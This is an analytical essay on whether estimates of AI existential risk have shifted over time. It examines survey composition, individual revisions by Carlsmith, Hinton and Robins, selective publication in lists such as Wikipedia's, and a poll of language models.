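Here V is the mean of people who had joined by the first survey, N is the newcomers' mean in the second, and n is their share of the second sample. The last term is the effect of the newcomers' arrival.

Even this version leaves out people who quit. If those who stop worrying about AI move to other work, the mean estimate among the remaining veterans rises without any of them changing their minds. Departures can also make it look as if a group has recruited new members. A reader of the 2024 survey of effective altruists noticed that centre-left respondents made up a larger share than in 2022, even though there were about 300 fewer of them, because the total number of respondents had dropped by about 40%.

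### How far could newcomers outnumber earlier members?

The mailing lists give dated but rough counts of the community at the start of the decade. The 135 people on the August 2020 list were "prominent" safety and governance researchers at selected organisations, with some independent ones. The 117 on the May 2021 list were people who studied long-term AI topics, or had done a lot of past work on them, at a shorter list of organisations. Many people must have been on both lists, so the counts can't be added together. Because the criteria differed, the fall from 135 to 117 doesn't mean the field shrank. Bensinger's total is also approximate. At OpenAI, for example, a colleague posted the survey in a chat channel of 85 people and guessed how many fitted the description.

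Both lists leave out most students, part-time researchers and staff of organisations that the senders didn't contact, so their totals are minimum figures for the field. A count that included those people could easily have been several times higher in the same year. Comparing a narrow count from 2020 with a broad one from 2026 would therefore overstate both the field's growth and the newcomers' share.

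If the field is defined consistently and nobody leaves, newcomers make up 1 − 1/k of it after it grows by a factor of k. They are half of a field that has doubled, two thirds of one that has tripled and 80% of one that has grown fivefold. Growth of 25% a year from August 2020 to February 2026 would multiply the field by about 3.4, making newcomers 71% of it. Departures would raise these shares.

A summit for leaders presumably has a higher proportion of veterans than the field as a whole, so newcomers could account for a much smaller share of the 59 published answers than of the field. The organisers didn't report how many of the answers came from newcomers.

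### A long series with a reversible question

The census of LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI risk since the late 2000s, is the nearest thing to a repeated survey of the wider community. *2022 Survey Results* lists eight earlier rounds, starting in 2009, and the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) continued the series. Most LessWrong readers don't work on AI safety, and in 2022 only 18% of respondents said their field was AI of any kind.

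The census shows how fast such a community can replace its members. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 72% of respondents had not taken an earlier round and that half had found the community within the past five years. The mean age was 27 in every round from 2009 to 2014, 28 in 2016 and 30 in 2022. If the same people had kept answering, the mean would have risen by 13 years between 2009 and 2022 instead of three.

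The number of respondents also varied far too much to measure the community's size. It was 166 in 2009, 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023. The organiser advertised the 2023 round in more places, and the number of respondents in AI rose from 32 in 2022 to 82 in 2023, but their share fell slightly.

One census question asks about a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. It doesn't specify AI, so it can't provide a catastrophe estimate in the sense used here. Its wording also makes it difficult to tell whether a community that talks a lot about AI was becoming more worried in general. A reader of the *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census Survey* (2023) pointed out that the question was the opposite of its title, "P(Global catastrophic risk)", because it asked for the chance that humanity would reach 2100 *without* such a catastrophe. The 2024 version reversed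 this and asked for the chance that humanity would *not* reach 2100 without one.

A person who put the risk at 30% should have answered 70% in 2023, when the question asked for the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and 30% in 2024. Plotting the raw answers would show a 40-point drop in a year, even though the person's estimate hadn't changed. In the 2022 round the median answer was 70% and the mean 59%. If that round used the 2023 wording, the median for catastrophe was 30% and the mean 41%. Some respondents may also have answered the question's title instead of its text, and a single number can't show which.

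### Are newcomers more worried or less?

The composition effect depends on how newcomers differ from veterans, and the difference could go either way. Newcomers may be more worried, because worry is a large part of why people leave other careers for AI safety. But as the field grows, more people also join from ordinary machine learning, which may make newcomers less worried, since some of these people want an interesting research job and have no strong views about extinction.

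The 2025 survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is relevant to the possibility that the community's membership changed. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and were not asked for a probability of catastrophe.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
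|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

People who take jobs in AI safety are not a random selection of academics and engineers. If they were, newcomers would clearly lower the field's average. The table includes about ten safety researchers at most, and most of them came from a fellowship in Cambridge that brings people into the field. If many of them were recent entrants, as seems likely, the table shows newcomers who are far more worried than ordinary researchers. But it doesn't compare newcomers with veterans, which is what we would need to measure the composition effect.

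The link Field found between familiarity with AI safety ideas and worry is also fairly weak. For example, people familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23²). Learning the concepts might make newcomers more worried, or worried people might be more likely to read about them.

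Field tried to test the effect of reading by giving the researchers in his sample one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a neutral news article. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to establish an effect.

The audience at Harvard in March 2026 reacted more strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the same 89 people before and after a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and a discussion with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. The median rose from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin.

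| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

Before the event, people who knew little about the subject gave estimates similar to those of people who knew a lot. We would expect this if people came more out of worry than because of what they knew. A field that people join out of worry could grow very fast without its average estimate changing much, because newcomers would arrive about as concerned as the veterans.

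After the event, the least familiar attendees were the most worried. The first two groups in the table made up about half of the audience and accounted for roughly nine tenths of the total increase. If something similar happens when people enter the AI safety field, recent recruits would give higher estimates than veterans for a while, and a surge in recruitment would raise the average. But Kestin and Soares measured the change immediately after a persuasive talk, when some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree. We don't know whether the change would last a month, let alone a career. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

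The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* provides a little evidence on how veterans' own views change. In it, 69% of respondents said that since their first year in the field they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario, in which a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Respondents compared their current views with their own earlier ones, so recruitment doesn't directly affect their answers. However, people who had left the field couldn't answer, and the others had to remember what they used to think.

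The survey's organisers suggest that people may have come to expect other disasters first, so the community had not necessarily become less worried overall. Most of the alternatives, such as many AI systems gradually gaining influence, had attracted attention only in the previous four years or so. Someone who once put 20% on "Superintelligence" and nothing on the other scenarios could have changed to 8% and 12%, keeping the total at 20%. By 2020 the median respondent gave only a 50% chance that an existential catastrophe caused by AI would come from one of the three scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control or pursue the wrong goals.

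### Bounds on the composition effect

The summit's organisers published enough about the distribution of answers to set approximate limits on how much newcomers could have mattered, even without knowing when the 2026 respondents joined. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A quarter were at or below 14%, half at or below 25% and three quarters at or below 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

Suppose half of the respondents joined after 2021. At one extreme, the veterans gave the lower half of the answers. Half of those answers lie between 5% and 14% and the rest between 14% and 25%, so the veterans' mean can't be much below 10%. At the other extreme, the newcomers gave the lower half and their mean is about 10%. Since the mean for all respondents is 34%, the veterans' mean must then be about 59%. The same method works for other shares of newcomers.

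| Newcomers' share of the 2026 answers | Veterans' mean in 2026 | Effect of newcomers on the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (12 people) | 20% to 42% | −7 to +14 points |
| 50% | 10% to 59% | −25 to +25 points |

These limits allow for any difference between the two groups, however unlikely. If newcomers are half of the sample and their mean is within 20 points of the veterans' mean, they shift the overall mean by at most 10 points in either direction. The veterans' mean would then be between 24% and 44%.

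That could be a rise or a fall, depending on the starting point. The veterans' change would be between −16 and +4 points from the 40% in Bensinger's second question, or between −6 and +14 points from the 30% in his first. These ranges don't account for sampling error or for differences in the questions' outcomes, causes and deadlines. They are also based on the assumption that people who were in the field by 2021 and attended the 2026 summit resemble the people who answered Bensinger, although only 5 of his 44 respondents are known to have come from MIRI and nobody has published a comparable breakdown for the summit.

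The surveys are therefore consistent with long-standing members having become somewhat more worried, somewhat less worried, or neither, but they make a very large rise in worry unlikely. Their mean estimate could have risen from 40% to 60% only if newcomers made up more than half of the summit's respondents and gave nearly all of its lowest answers.

The summit's organisers could have narrowed this down a great deal by also asking respondents what year they began working on AI safety. They compared respondents who expected AGI by 2032 with those who expected it later, and found that the first group wanted more resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. They could have compared newer and more established respondents in the same way. The LessWrong census goes further by letting respondents enter a key that links their answers across rounds, so its organiser can sometimes see how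 one person's answers changed. If the census included a question about AI alone, with the same wording each year, the linked answers would form a small panel.

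## What do people who gave more than one estimate show?

When one person publishes two estimates, a change in respondents cannot explain the difference between them. If the question also stayed the same, the difference is a within-person change.

Even when the same person gives both estimates, the definition and deadline may differ. They may mean extinction in one interview and a ruined civilisation in the next, or this century and then the next ten years. Their answers can also vary from day to day. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, but said in a footnote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. Suppose he was equally likely to say 1%, 5% or 10% on any given day. Two answers a year apart would then show a rise one time in three,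 even if nothing had changed his view.

### The estimates that have dates

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, added a revised figure to his report a year later. Liam Robins, a mathematics student who writes about AI policy, explained his revision in detail in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), which compares the new figure with the 3.38% he had published the year before. The figures from Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei come from interviews. *AI vs hoomans* (2024) reposts a Guardian report of what Hinton said on BBC radio, and the rest are in International Business Times and Axios. None of the estimates comes with a stated condition.

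| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Carlsmith |
| | May 2022 | Over 10% | The same | By 2070 | Carlsmith |
| Hinton | Before December 2024 | 10% | A "catastrophic outcome for humanity" | None reported | *AI vs hoomans* |
| | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within three decades | *AI vs hoomans* |
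| | September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | International Business Times |
| Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None | International Business Times |
| | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios |
| Robins | June 2025 | 3.38% | "Doom" | By 2040 | Robins |
| | August 2026 | 17.42% | "Doom" | Not stated | Robins |

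Only Carlsmith and Robins revised an answer to roughly the same question. Amodei's 25% is the top of his earlier range, so he may not have changed his mind. Replacing the range with its midpoint would show a rise of 7.5 points that he never claimed. His two phrases also may not mean the same thing, since things could go really badly without a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

Toby Ord isn't in the table because he doesn't seem to have published a second estimate. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next century. People still quote that number, but if a chart lists it under 2026, it is still his 2020 estimate for a period ending around 2120.

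Repeating an old estimate can make it look as if someone has revised their view. In September 2026, International Business Times gave Amodei's range as 10–25%, which dates from 2023. A reader who assumed the range was current would conclude that he had become less worried since 2025, when he told Axios 25%.

Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates can't be properly compared with his later 20% either, because that figure covers a single year. His September 2026 warning gives no number; Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. He sounds more alarmed there than in his 2023 list, but "meaningful" could describe 5% or 50%.

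### How Carlsmith's estimate doubled

Carlsmith's 5% is the product of six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. By 2070:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
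4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

> 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that could happen without one of the steps. In May 2022, he wrote that his estimate had risen above 10%. The outcome and deadline were the same, so this is the clearest revision in the table.

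He doesn't say in his note which steps he changed, but expecting AI sooner is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If he had become certain that such systems would be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else, the product would have risen only to 5.1/0.65, or 7.9%. Scaling up the extra point or two as well gives at most about 11%.

Modest changes to the steps would have been enough to double the result. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, each an increase of no more than 12 percentage points, gives 10.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

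His new figure is also just above the range he had attributed to mood. This makes a real change of view more likely, although a gloomy mood could explain part of the increase.

### Hinton's 10% and its deadlines

In December 2024, the BBC's Today programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his analysis since giving a 10% chance of catastrophe. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he said. When guest editor Sajid Javid, a former chancellor, remarked that the estimate was going up, Hinton answered, "If anything." Someone compiling estimates could cite this exchange as evidence that his estimate was unchanged or that it was rising.

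The question had also changed, from a catastrophic outcome with no reported deadline to extinction within thirty years. A narrower outcome and a deadline should both lower the number, so if Hinton was accounting for these differences, he had become considerably more worried. He probably wasn't accounting for them, since Fortune reports that in another interview he gave the same 10–20% for AI taking over, with no deadline, and called it a "wild guess".

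Then, in September 2026, he told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. Given the shorter deadline, this appears to be a rise from the 10–20% he gave in 2024, although it would look like a fall if the two figures were simply plotted in order. If the 2024 risk were spread evenly over thirty years, it would come to between 3.5% and 7.2% per decade, so a 10% risk in one decade is 1.4 to 2.9 times as high.

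But Hinton never said that the risk was spread evenly. Someone who expects most of the danger soon can believe in a 10% risk over ten years and a 20% risk over thirty at the same time. The chance of extinction in the later years, if humanity survives the first ten, would then be

> (20% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 11%

Hinton might have given the same ten-year figure in 2024 if anyone had asked him for one.

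If he did change his mind, he may have come to expect superintelligence sooner without thinking it any more dangerous. So if someone gives the same figure for a shorter deadline, and both figures are their own considered estimates, they now either think the total risk is higher or expect more of it to come soon.

That last condition is doubtful here. The 10% figure was already in the news because Evan Hubinger had just given an estimate of more than 10% for the same outcome and deadline. Chivers presents Hinton as backing an Anthropic researcher's warning. Hinton only declined to object to the number, so his remark isn't precise enough to count as a revision.

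### From 3.38% to 17.42%

Unusually, Robins published the model behind both of his estimates. He started with eleven claims that Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, had collected as possible reasons to reject AI doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". Robins gave most of them a probability, combined these into what he called his "inside view", and then adjusted the result to account for reasons to distrust it.

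In 2025 his inside view was 37.5%. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters considered doom unlikely, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. This gave 3.38%. By August 2026 his inside view was 42.22%. He had dropped two of the corrections and replaced the one for superforecasters with a weighted average, in which their median of 0.88% counted for 60% and his own view for 40%:

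> 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Combining the old and new parts of the model separates the two causes of the rise.

| | Old correction | New correction |
|---|---|---|
| Old premises (37.5%) | 3.38% | 15.5% |
| New premises (42.22%) | 3.80% | 17.42% |

The changed premises add 0.4 points under the old correction and 1.9 under the new one. Kitagawa's formula averages these two figures, and so attributes about 1 point of the 14-point rise to the premises and about 13 to the correction. Robins himself says most of the increase came from changing the model.

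Even the small change in premises was mostly about timing. He lowered the chance that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%, which by itself raises the inside view to 41.9% (a factor of 95/85). His other two changes nearly cancelled out. He lowered the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%, and raised the chance that people would stop a misaligned AGI in time from 20% to 30%, because recent incidents had drawn attention without causing a catastrophe.

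The treatment of superforecasters made the biggest difference in the correction. With the new premises, dropping the other two factors raises the estimate from 3.8% to 8.4%, and using the weighted average raises it further to 17.4%. Robins calls the 60% weight he gave superforecasters "largely arbitrary", and every ten points added to it lower the estimate by about four points. If he had kept the 80% weight he says he gave them in 2025, his new estimate would have been 9.1%.

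The old figure also contains a mistake: Robins called his three multipliers Bayes factors but applied them to a probability, whereas Bayes factors multiply odds. A probability of 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.6, and multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. If he had applied the same multipliers to the odds in 2025, the rise left to explain would have been about 12 points instead of 14.

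The 13 points partly reflect new evidence, which can change a correction too. Robins trusts superforecasters less partly because they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. He dropped the factor for unworried insiders partly because insiders had begun to speak out. The evidence he cites includes a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories called for government help in pacing AI progress.

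Robins may instead have chosen factors until the answer felt right. He wrote in 2025 that he had put the risk at 1–5% before he built the model, and he added the corrections because the inside view "seemed far too high". If he did choose them that way, the main change by 2026 was that 17% no longer felt too high to him, and the model does little to explain why.

Robins's estimate also changed several times between the two headline figures. The first version of his 2025 post gave 2.76%, and he raised it to 3.38% eleven days later. That July, on Shapira's episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he began at 3%, weakened all three correction factors during the debate and finished at 8%. About a third of the apparent year-long rise therefore happened within a few weeks. He also said his gut feeling was still about 5%, so someone compiling estimates could accurately take 3%, 5% or 8% from the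 same recording.

### Counting the revisions

In both like-for-like comparisons, the second estimate was higher. Robins only just qualifies, because his first estimate ran to 2040 and his second includes a superforecaster median for the death of 10% of humanity by 2050. If Hinton's "Not really" counts as an unchanged estimate in 2024, despite the new wording, the tally is two up and one unchanged.

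Two revisions can't establish a direction. If rises and falls were equally likely, both would be rises a quarter of the time. Meeting the usual 5% significance level would take six independent revisions, all in the same direction. The 49 researchers who answered Baobao Zhang's team again in 2019 would have been a much better sample, but they gave new forecasts only of when HLMI would arrive.

Estimates sometimes fall. In one online discussion, a reader reminded a researcher that he had said his estimate dropped by "an order of magnitude", and suggested that it must have started between 1% and 10%. The researcher agreed that this sounded about right. He isn't in the tally because these are rough ranges recalled afterwards, not two dated figures.

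People whose views stay the same are even harder to find, because "I still think 10%" is rarely worth an article. Suppose 100 people reconsider their estimates, and 15 raise them, 5 lower them and 80 leave them unchanged. If everyone who changed publishes the new number, but only one in twenty of the others does, there will be 15 rises, 5 falls and 4 unchanged estimates in print, so the 80% who didn't change will account for only a sixth of what is published. Shapira told Robins that he probably held the show's record for the most meaningful update, and that episode is the one with a changed estimate in its title.

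The revisions aren't independent either. Robins moved from 3% to 8% while talking to someone who puts the chance of doom at about 50%, and later cited warnings from lab staff as a reason for going higher. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it. If any two people's revisions have a correlation of 0.5, ten revisions carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5)).

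People also react to the same events. In a later essay, Carlsmith says that many people become much more worried when a model such as GPT-4 appears, and that this can make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so soon. It makes less sense if they had, because a consistent forecaster can't expect their own estimate to rise on average. For example, someone might have an estimate of 10% and think the next model is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If an alarming model would raise their estimate to 15%, a reassuring one should lower it to 5%. If it would lower it by less, their estimate should already be above 10%. A run of upward revisions could therefore mean that events were worse than people had reason to expect, or that people hadn't allowed for progress they could have foreseen.

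## How does selective publication distort the record?

Lists of individual estimates leave out nearly everyone who has a view about AI catastrophe. To appear on one, a person has to form a number, get a chance to give it (usually because somebody asks) and decide to say it in public. Someone then has to report it, and a compiler has to find the report and add it to the list. The size of the number can affect whether it gets through each stage. If that effect changes over time, the record changes even when people's views stay the same.

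A mild preference for higher estimates compounds when it is repeated at every stage. If people who put the probability of catastrophe at 20% are one and a half times as likely to get through each of the five stages as people who put it at 1%, their estimates are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely to end up on a list.

### Where estimates drop out

Some people never form an estimate. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, dismisses any figure as a wild guess, although he thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Someone who finds the idea far-fetched has little reason to work out whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.001%. But people with high estimates can object to the number too. AI Impacts lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, at about 100%, and a reader of the online discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*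 suggested talking about policies instead of asking each other for a p(doom). If people followed that advice, high estimates could disappear from the record along with low ones.

The way a question is asked can also distort the record. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015) describes a collection of forecasts of human-level AI, some of which came from a group who had apparently chosen between AI within 70 years, much later or never. The collection counted only those who chose the first option, so it would have shown forecasts of 70 years almost regardless of what the group as a whole believed. Interviews about risk can have the same effect. Geoffrey Hinton's remark about 10% on Newsnight can be listed as an estimate, but a guest who simply called that figure absurd would have left no number to record.

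AI Impacts also expects people to state a view more often when they think others don't share it. "Homeopathy works" gets more search results than "homeopathy doesn't work", though most people probably don't think it works. Similarly, people whose estimate of catastrophe is 0% or 99% should be more likely to state it than people whose estimate is 5%. People who expect an upheaval soon also have more reason to talk about it than people who expect it in a century.

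Reporters and researchers then choose what to repeat. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk warns that people can easily sensationalise such estimates, even when the original coverage was responsible. Beard, Rowe and Fox's *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* found that researchers in the field still often cite poorly founded estimates when better ones exist.

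Surveys suffer less from selective publication because answering is the default, most are anonymous, and people usually agree to take part before they see the questions. Non-response is still a problem. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated that selection made the median forecast of human-level AI too early by less than a decade.

### What the lists keep and what they lose

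The main compilations follow different rules. Wikipedia has a table of well-known people's estimates, and Simon Fraser University has a chart. Michael Aird tried to include every estimate he could find in his *Database of existential risk estimates*, which he began in 2020 while working with the research group Convergence Analysis.

| | Wikipedia | Simon Fraser University | Aird |
|---|---|---|---|
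| Who gets in | Mostly well-known people with a citable statement | People with published interviews, survey answers, posts or statements | Anyone whose estimate Aird or a reader found |
| Ranges | Shown as given | Shown as given | Shown as given |
| Dates | For 30 of 39 people | Arranged by position and probability, not by date | Year of each estimate |
| Old values | Mostly replaced, a few kept in notes | None mentioned in the caption | Kept in separate rows or notes |

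In November 2026, the median in Wikipedia's table of P(doom) estimates was 20%, counting ranges at their midpoints and two entries of "more than 0%" as low values. That is twice the median from the latest ESPAI. The difference is only weak evidence of selection, because the table mixes researchers with executives, journalists and a streamer, and their definitions of doom vary. Many of the people listed are also well known partly because they warn about AI.

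The table has a date column, which invites readers to look for a trend.

| Year in the date column | People | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 35% |
| 2024 | 7 | 15% |
| 2025 | 11 | 17.5% |
| 2026 | 5 | 10% |

If the figures are taken literally, worry fell by more than two thirds while public alarm grew. But the groups are tiny, and some of the dates are wrong. The estimate of 5–50% from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a date in May 2025, but it comes from a 2011 interview and the date is the day an editor consulted it. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is from 2023 but has the date of his 2025 interview with Axios. Moving it back to 2023 would lower the 2023 median from 35% to 20%.

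Corrections can also look like changes of mind. An earlier version listed Yoshua Bengio at 50%, and the current one lists him at 20%, a figure from a July 2023 interview. In that interview, he gave a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, so an editor had probably copied the wrong number.

Some entries are based on remarks that were not meant as estimates. Yann LeCun is listed at "<0.01%" because he said that doom was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90% because he wrote that he had little sympathy for people who put the chance of AI takeover below 10% or above 90% if transformative AI came very soon. An analyst who uses midpoints would put him at 50%, although he was only rejecting overconfidence.

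Simon Fraser University groups people by their reasoning about whether outside controls on AI would be enough, from "tractable" to "near-certain". It also flags those who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier systems. This helps readers see why two people who both estimate a 20% chance of catastrophe might disagree about what to do. The grouping is less useful for studying change, since someone's estimate could rise from 15% to 30% without changing their group.

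Changes are easier to follow in Aird's database, which lists AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's estimates as 33–50% in 2014 and 5–30% in 2020. According to a note there, he may have become more optimistic, or at least one of the figures may not reflect a stable belief. The database also includes people whom a list of famous names would leave out, such as James Fodor, who put the risk at 0.05% in a reply to Toby Ord's 10% estimate. But Aird last updated it on 1 May 2023, just as many well-known people were starting to publish percentages.

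Copying has introduced errors into some of the entries. *xrisk questions*, a machine-readable copy, replaces every range with a single number. It lists Ben Garfinkel's 0.1–1% as 5.5% instead of 0.55%, Paul Christiano's 10% as 1% and Jaan Tallinn's 33–50% as 4,150%. The mean of the dozen unconditional AI entries is 358%, when it should be about 16%. Tallinn's entry is obviously wrong, but the other two look plausible.

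Replacing an old value can also change the question. An earlier version of the campaign group PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* described Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction within 30 years if AI is unregulated. PauseAI now quotes him as saying "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, and mentions his earlier 10% in a note. Humanity survives in many futures that aren't good, so this replacement can't show how far his view moved.

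AI Impacts has a better layout for this purpose because it gives each outcome and year its own row. Ord has two rows for 2020. One gives 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. The other gives 20% for humanity failing to survive and stay in charge of its future, if something more intelligent appears this century. If Ord had only one row, his estimate could seem to double when an editor replaced the 10% with the 20%.

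### A trend without any change of mind

Suppose 100 people hold fixed estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. At first, one in ten publishes an estimate, whether that estimate is high or low. Later, half of those with estimates of 20% or above have published, but still only one in ten of the others have.

| View | People | Published at first | Published later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 4 | 4 |
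| 5% | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| **Mean** | 13.9% | 13.9% | 28.1% |

The published median quadruples and the published mean doubles, although nobody has changed their mind. If half of the people at 1% then responded publicly, the published median would drop from 20% to 1%, and the mean would drop to 16.7%.

In general, if n people hold view x and a share r of them publish,

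> published mean = Σ n × r × x / Σ n × r

where each sum runs over all the views. Only the relative sizes of the publication rates matter. If everyone became five times as likely to speak, there would be far more estimates in print with the same average, so a surge in the number of estimates isn't enough to create a trend. An analyst who knew the rates could undo the selection by dividing each group's published count by its rate. But that requires knowing how many people with each view stayed silent.

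Selective publication can mislead even if publication rates never change. Suppose people at 20% or above are always five times as likely to publish as the others, and ten people move from 5% to 20%. The true mean rises from 13.9% to 15.4%, but the published mean falls from 28.1% to 27.5%, because the ten are now more likely to publish and their answer of 20% is below the published average. A list with constant selection may therefore show the wrong direction of change, whereas a survey whose bias is a constant number of percentage points can still measure change correctly.

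### Did high estimates become easier to say?

In 2021, Rob Bensinger suspected that public estimates from the AI safety community were too low. In the discussion of his survey, he argued that people sound like sober scientists when they call a risk unlikely but serious, and like crackpots when they call it likely. He added that they might also keep quiet to avoid starting a panic. Another participant remembered feeling uneasy about giving answers of around 65% in the August 2020 survey because they expected respected colleagues to say 10%.

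If people were understating their estimates in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than named statements. Bensinger's survey did, with medians of 20% and 30%. The August 2020 survey fits the theory less well. Its median was 10%, the same as the median of the seven AI estimates from named authors in the May 2020 version of Aird's database. The survey's mean was higher, at about 23% compared with 17%, which leaves room for some understatement, but seven estimates with different definitions can't establish it. Aird also pointed out in the 2021 discussion that three earlier anonymous surveys had all given lower averages than Bensinger's.

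By September 2026, high estimates were attracting wide attention. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views and that the story became much bigger when Evan Hubinger backed him. This attention gave editors a reason to ask other insiders for their estimates, and insiders who agreed with Hubinger could now say so without being the first.

That doesn't show that laboratory staff had been hiding such estimates before. Hubinger's figure could have been new or years old, and his statement is evidence only that he was willing to give it in September 2026. Speaking still drew criticism, since many people treated his post as a blunder or as marketing before Anthropic's planned share sale. Not all the new attention went to high estimates. Two of the five people with 2026 dates in Wikipedia's table gave estimates of 5% or below.

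Selection in the opposite direction is at least as plausible. If sceptics like LeCun decline to give numbers, published averages are too high in every year. The effect on the trend depends on whether sceptics are becoming more or less willing to answer. As p(doom) becomes a standard interview question, more of them may answer "basically zero", which would lower the published average.

Researchers could ask the same laboratory staff for an anonymous estimate and for the number they would give a journalist. If the gap between the two changed from one year to the next, that would be direct evidence of a change in what people are willing to say. Without such data, it is uncertain whether selective publication raises or lowers the published estimates in 2026, although it has probably become easier for insiders to state high numbers.

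### Anchoring on published figures

Published estimates also affect people who haven't yet formed their own. In 2020, Aird guessed that most readers of *Database of existential risk estimates* had seen figures from the 2008 Oxford survey, and he believed those figures had contributed to his own career change. He expected Ord's numbers to have the same influence, perhaps for another dozen years. By collecting many estimates, he hoped to throw "anchors in many directions" so that their effects would partly cancel out. That works only if the collection isn't skewed towards high or low numbers.

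Selective publication can change the estimates people give, because people may anchor on published figures. Suppose everyone gives the published mean a weight of one fifth and their own reasoning a weight of four fifths. If selection raises the published mean from 13.9% to 28.1%, as in the example, their answers rise by 0.2 × 14.2, or 2.8 percentage points. Even a perfectly representative survey would then find a real rise in stated estimates, though no new evidence about AI had caused it. The one-fifth weight is illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured it for catastrophe estimates.

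Some people say how much they defer to others. In 2024, Hinton gave more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. According to Aird, the researcher Rohin Shah's 5% in the database is his opinion before adjusting for others' views. Lists put both kinds of estimate in the same column, so a compiler who switched from one of Hinton's figures to the other would record a large change even though Hinton's opinion had stayed the same.

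### What do 241 language models add?

Language models learn from the written record, so their answers might reveal what it contains. In November 2026, Kauk sent the ESPAI's general question to models from 33 developers through OpenRouter, a service that provides many companies' models. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely of four causes and a short explanation. He repeated each query five times at every available reasoning setting, without web access, for about $35 in total.

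The median was 10%, and the answers varied far less than those of the researchers surveyed in 2023. At the default settings, the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

Kauk found no clear link between a model's release date and its estimate. The estimated odds rose by 6% for each later year of release, but the 95% interval runs from an 8% fall to a 22% rise. Over three years, those rates would take a 10% estimate to between 8% and 17%, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial trend. Estimates from newer models varied less from model to model. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for later ones.

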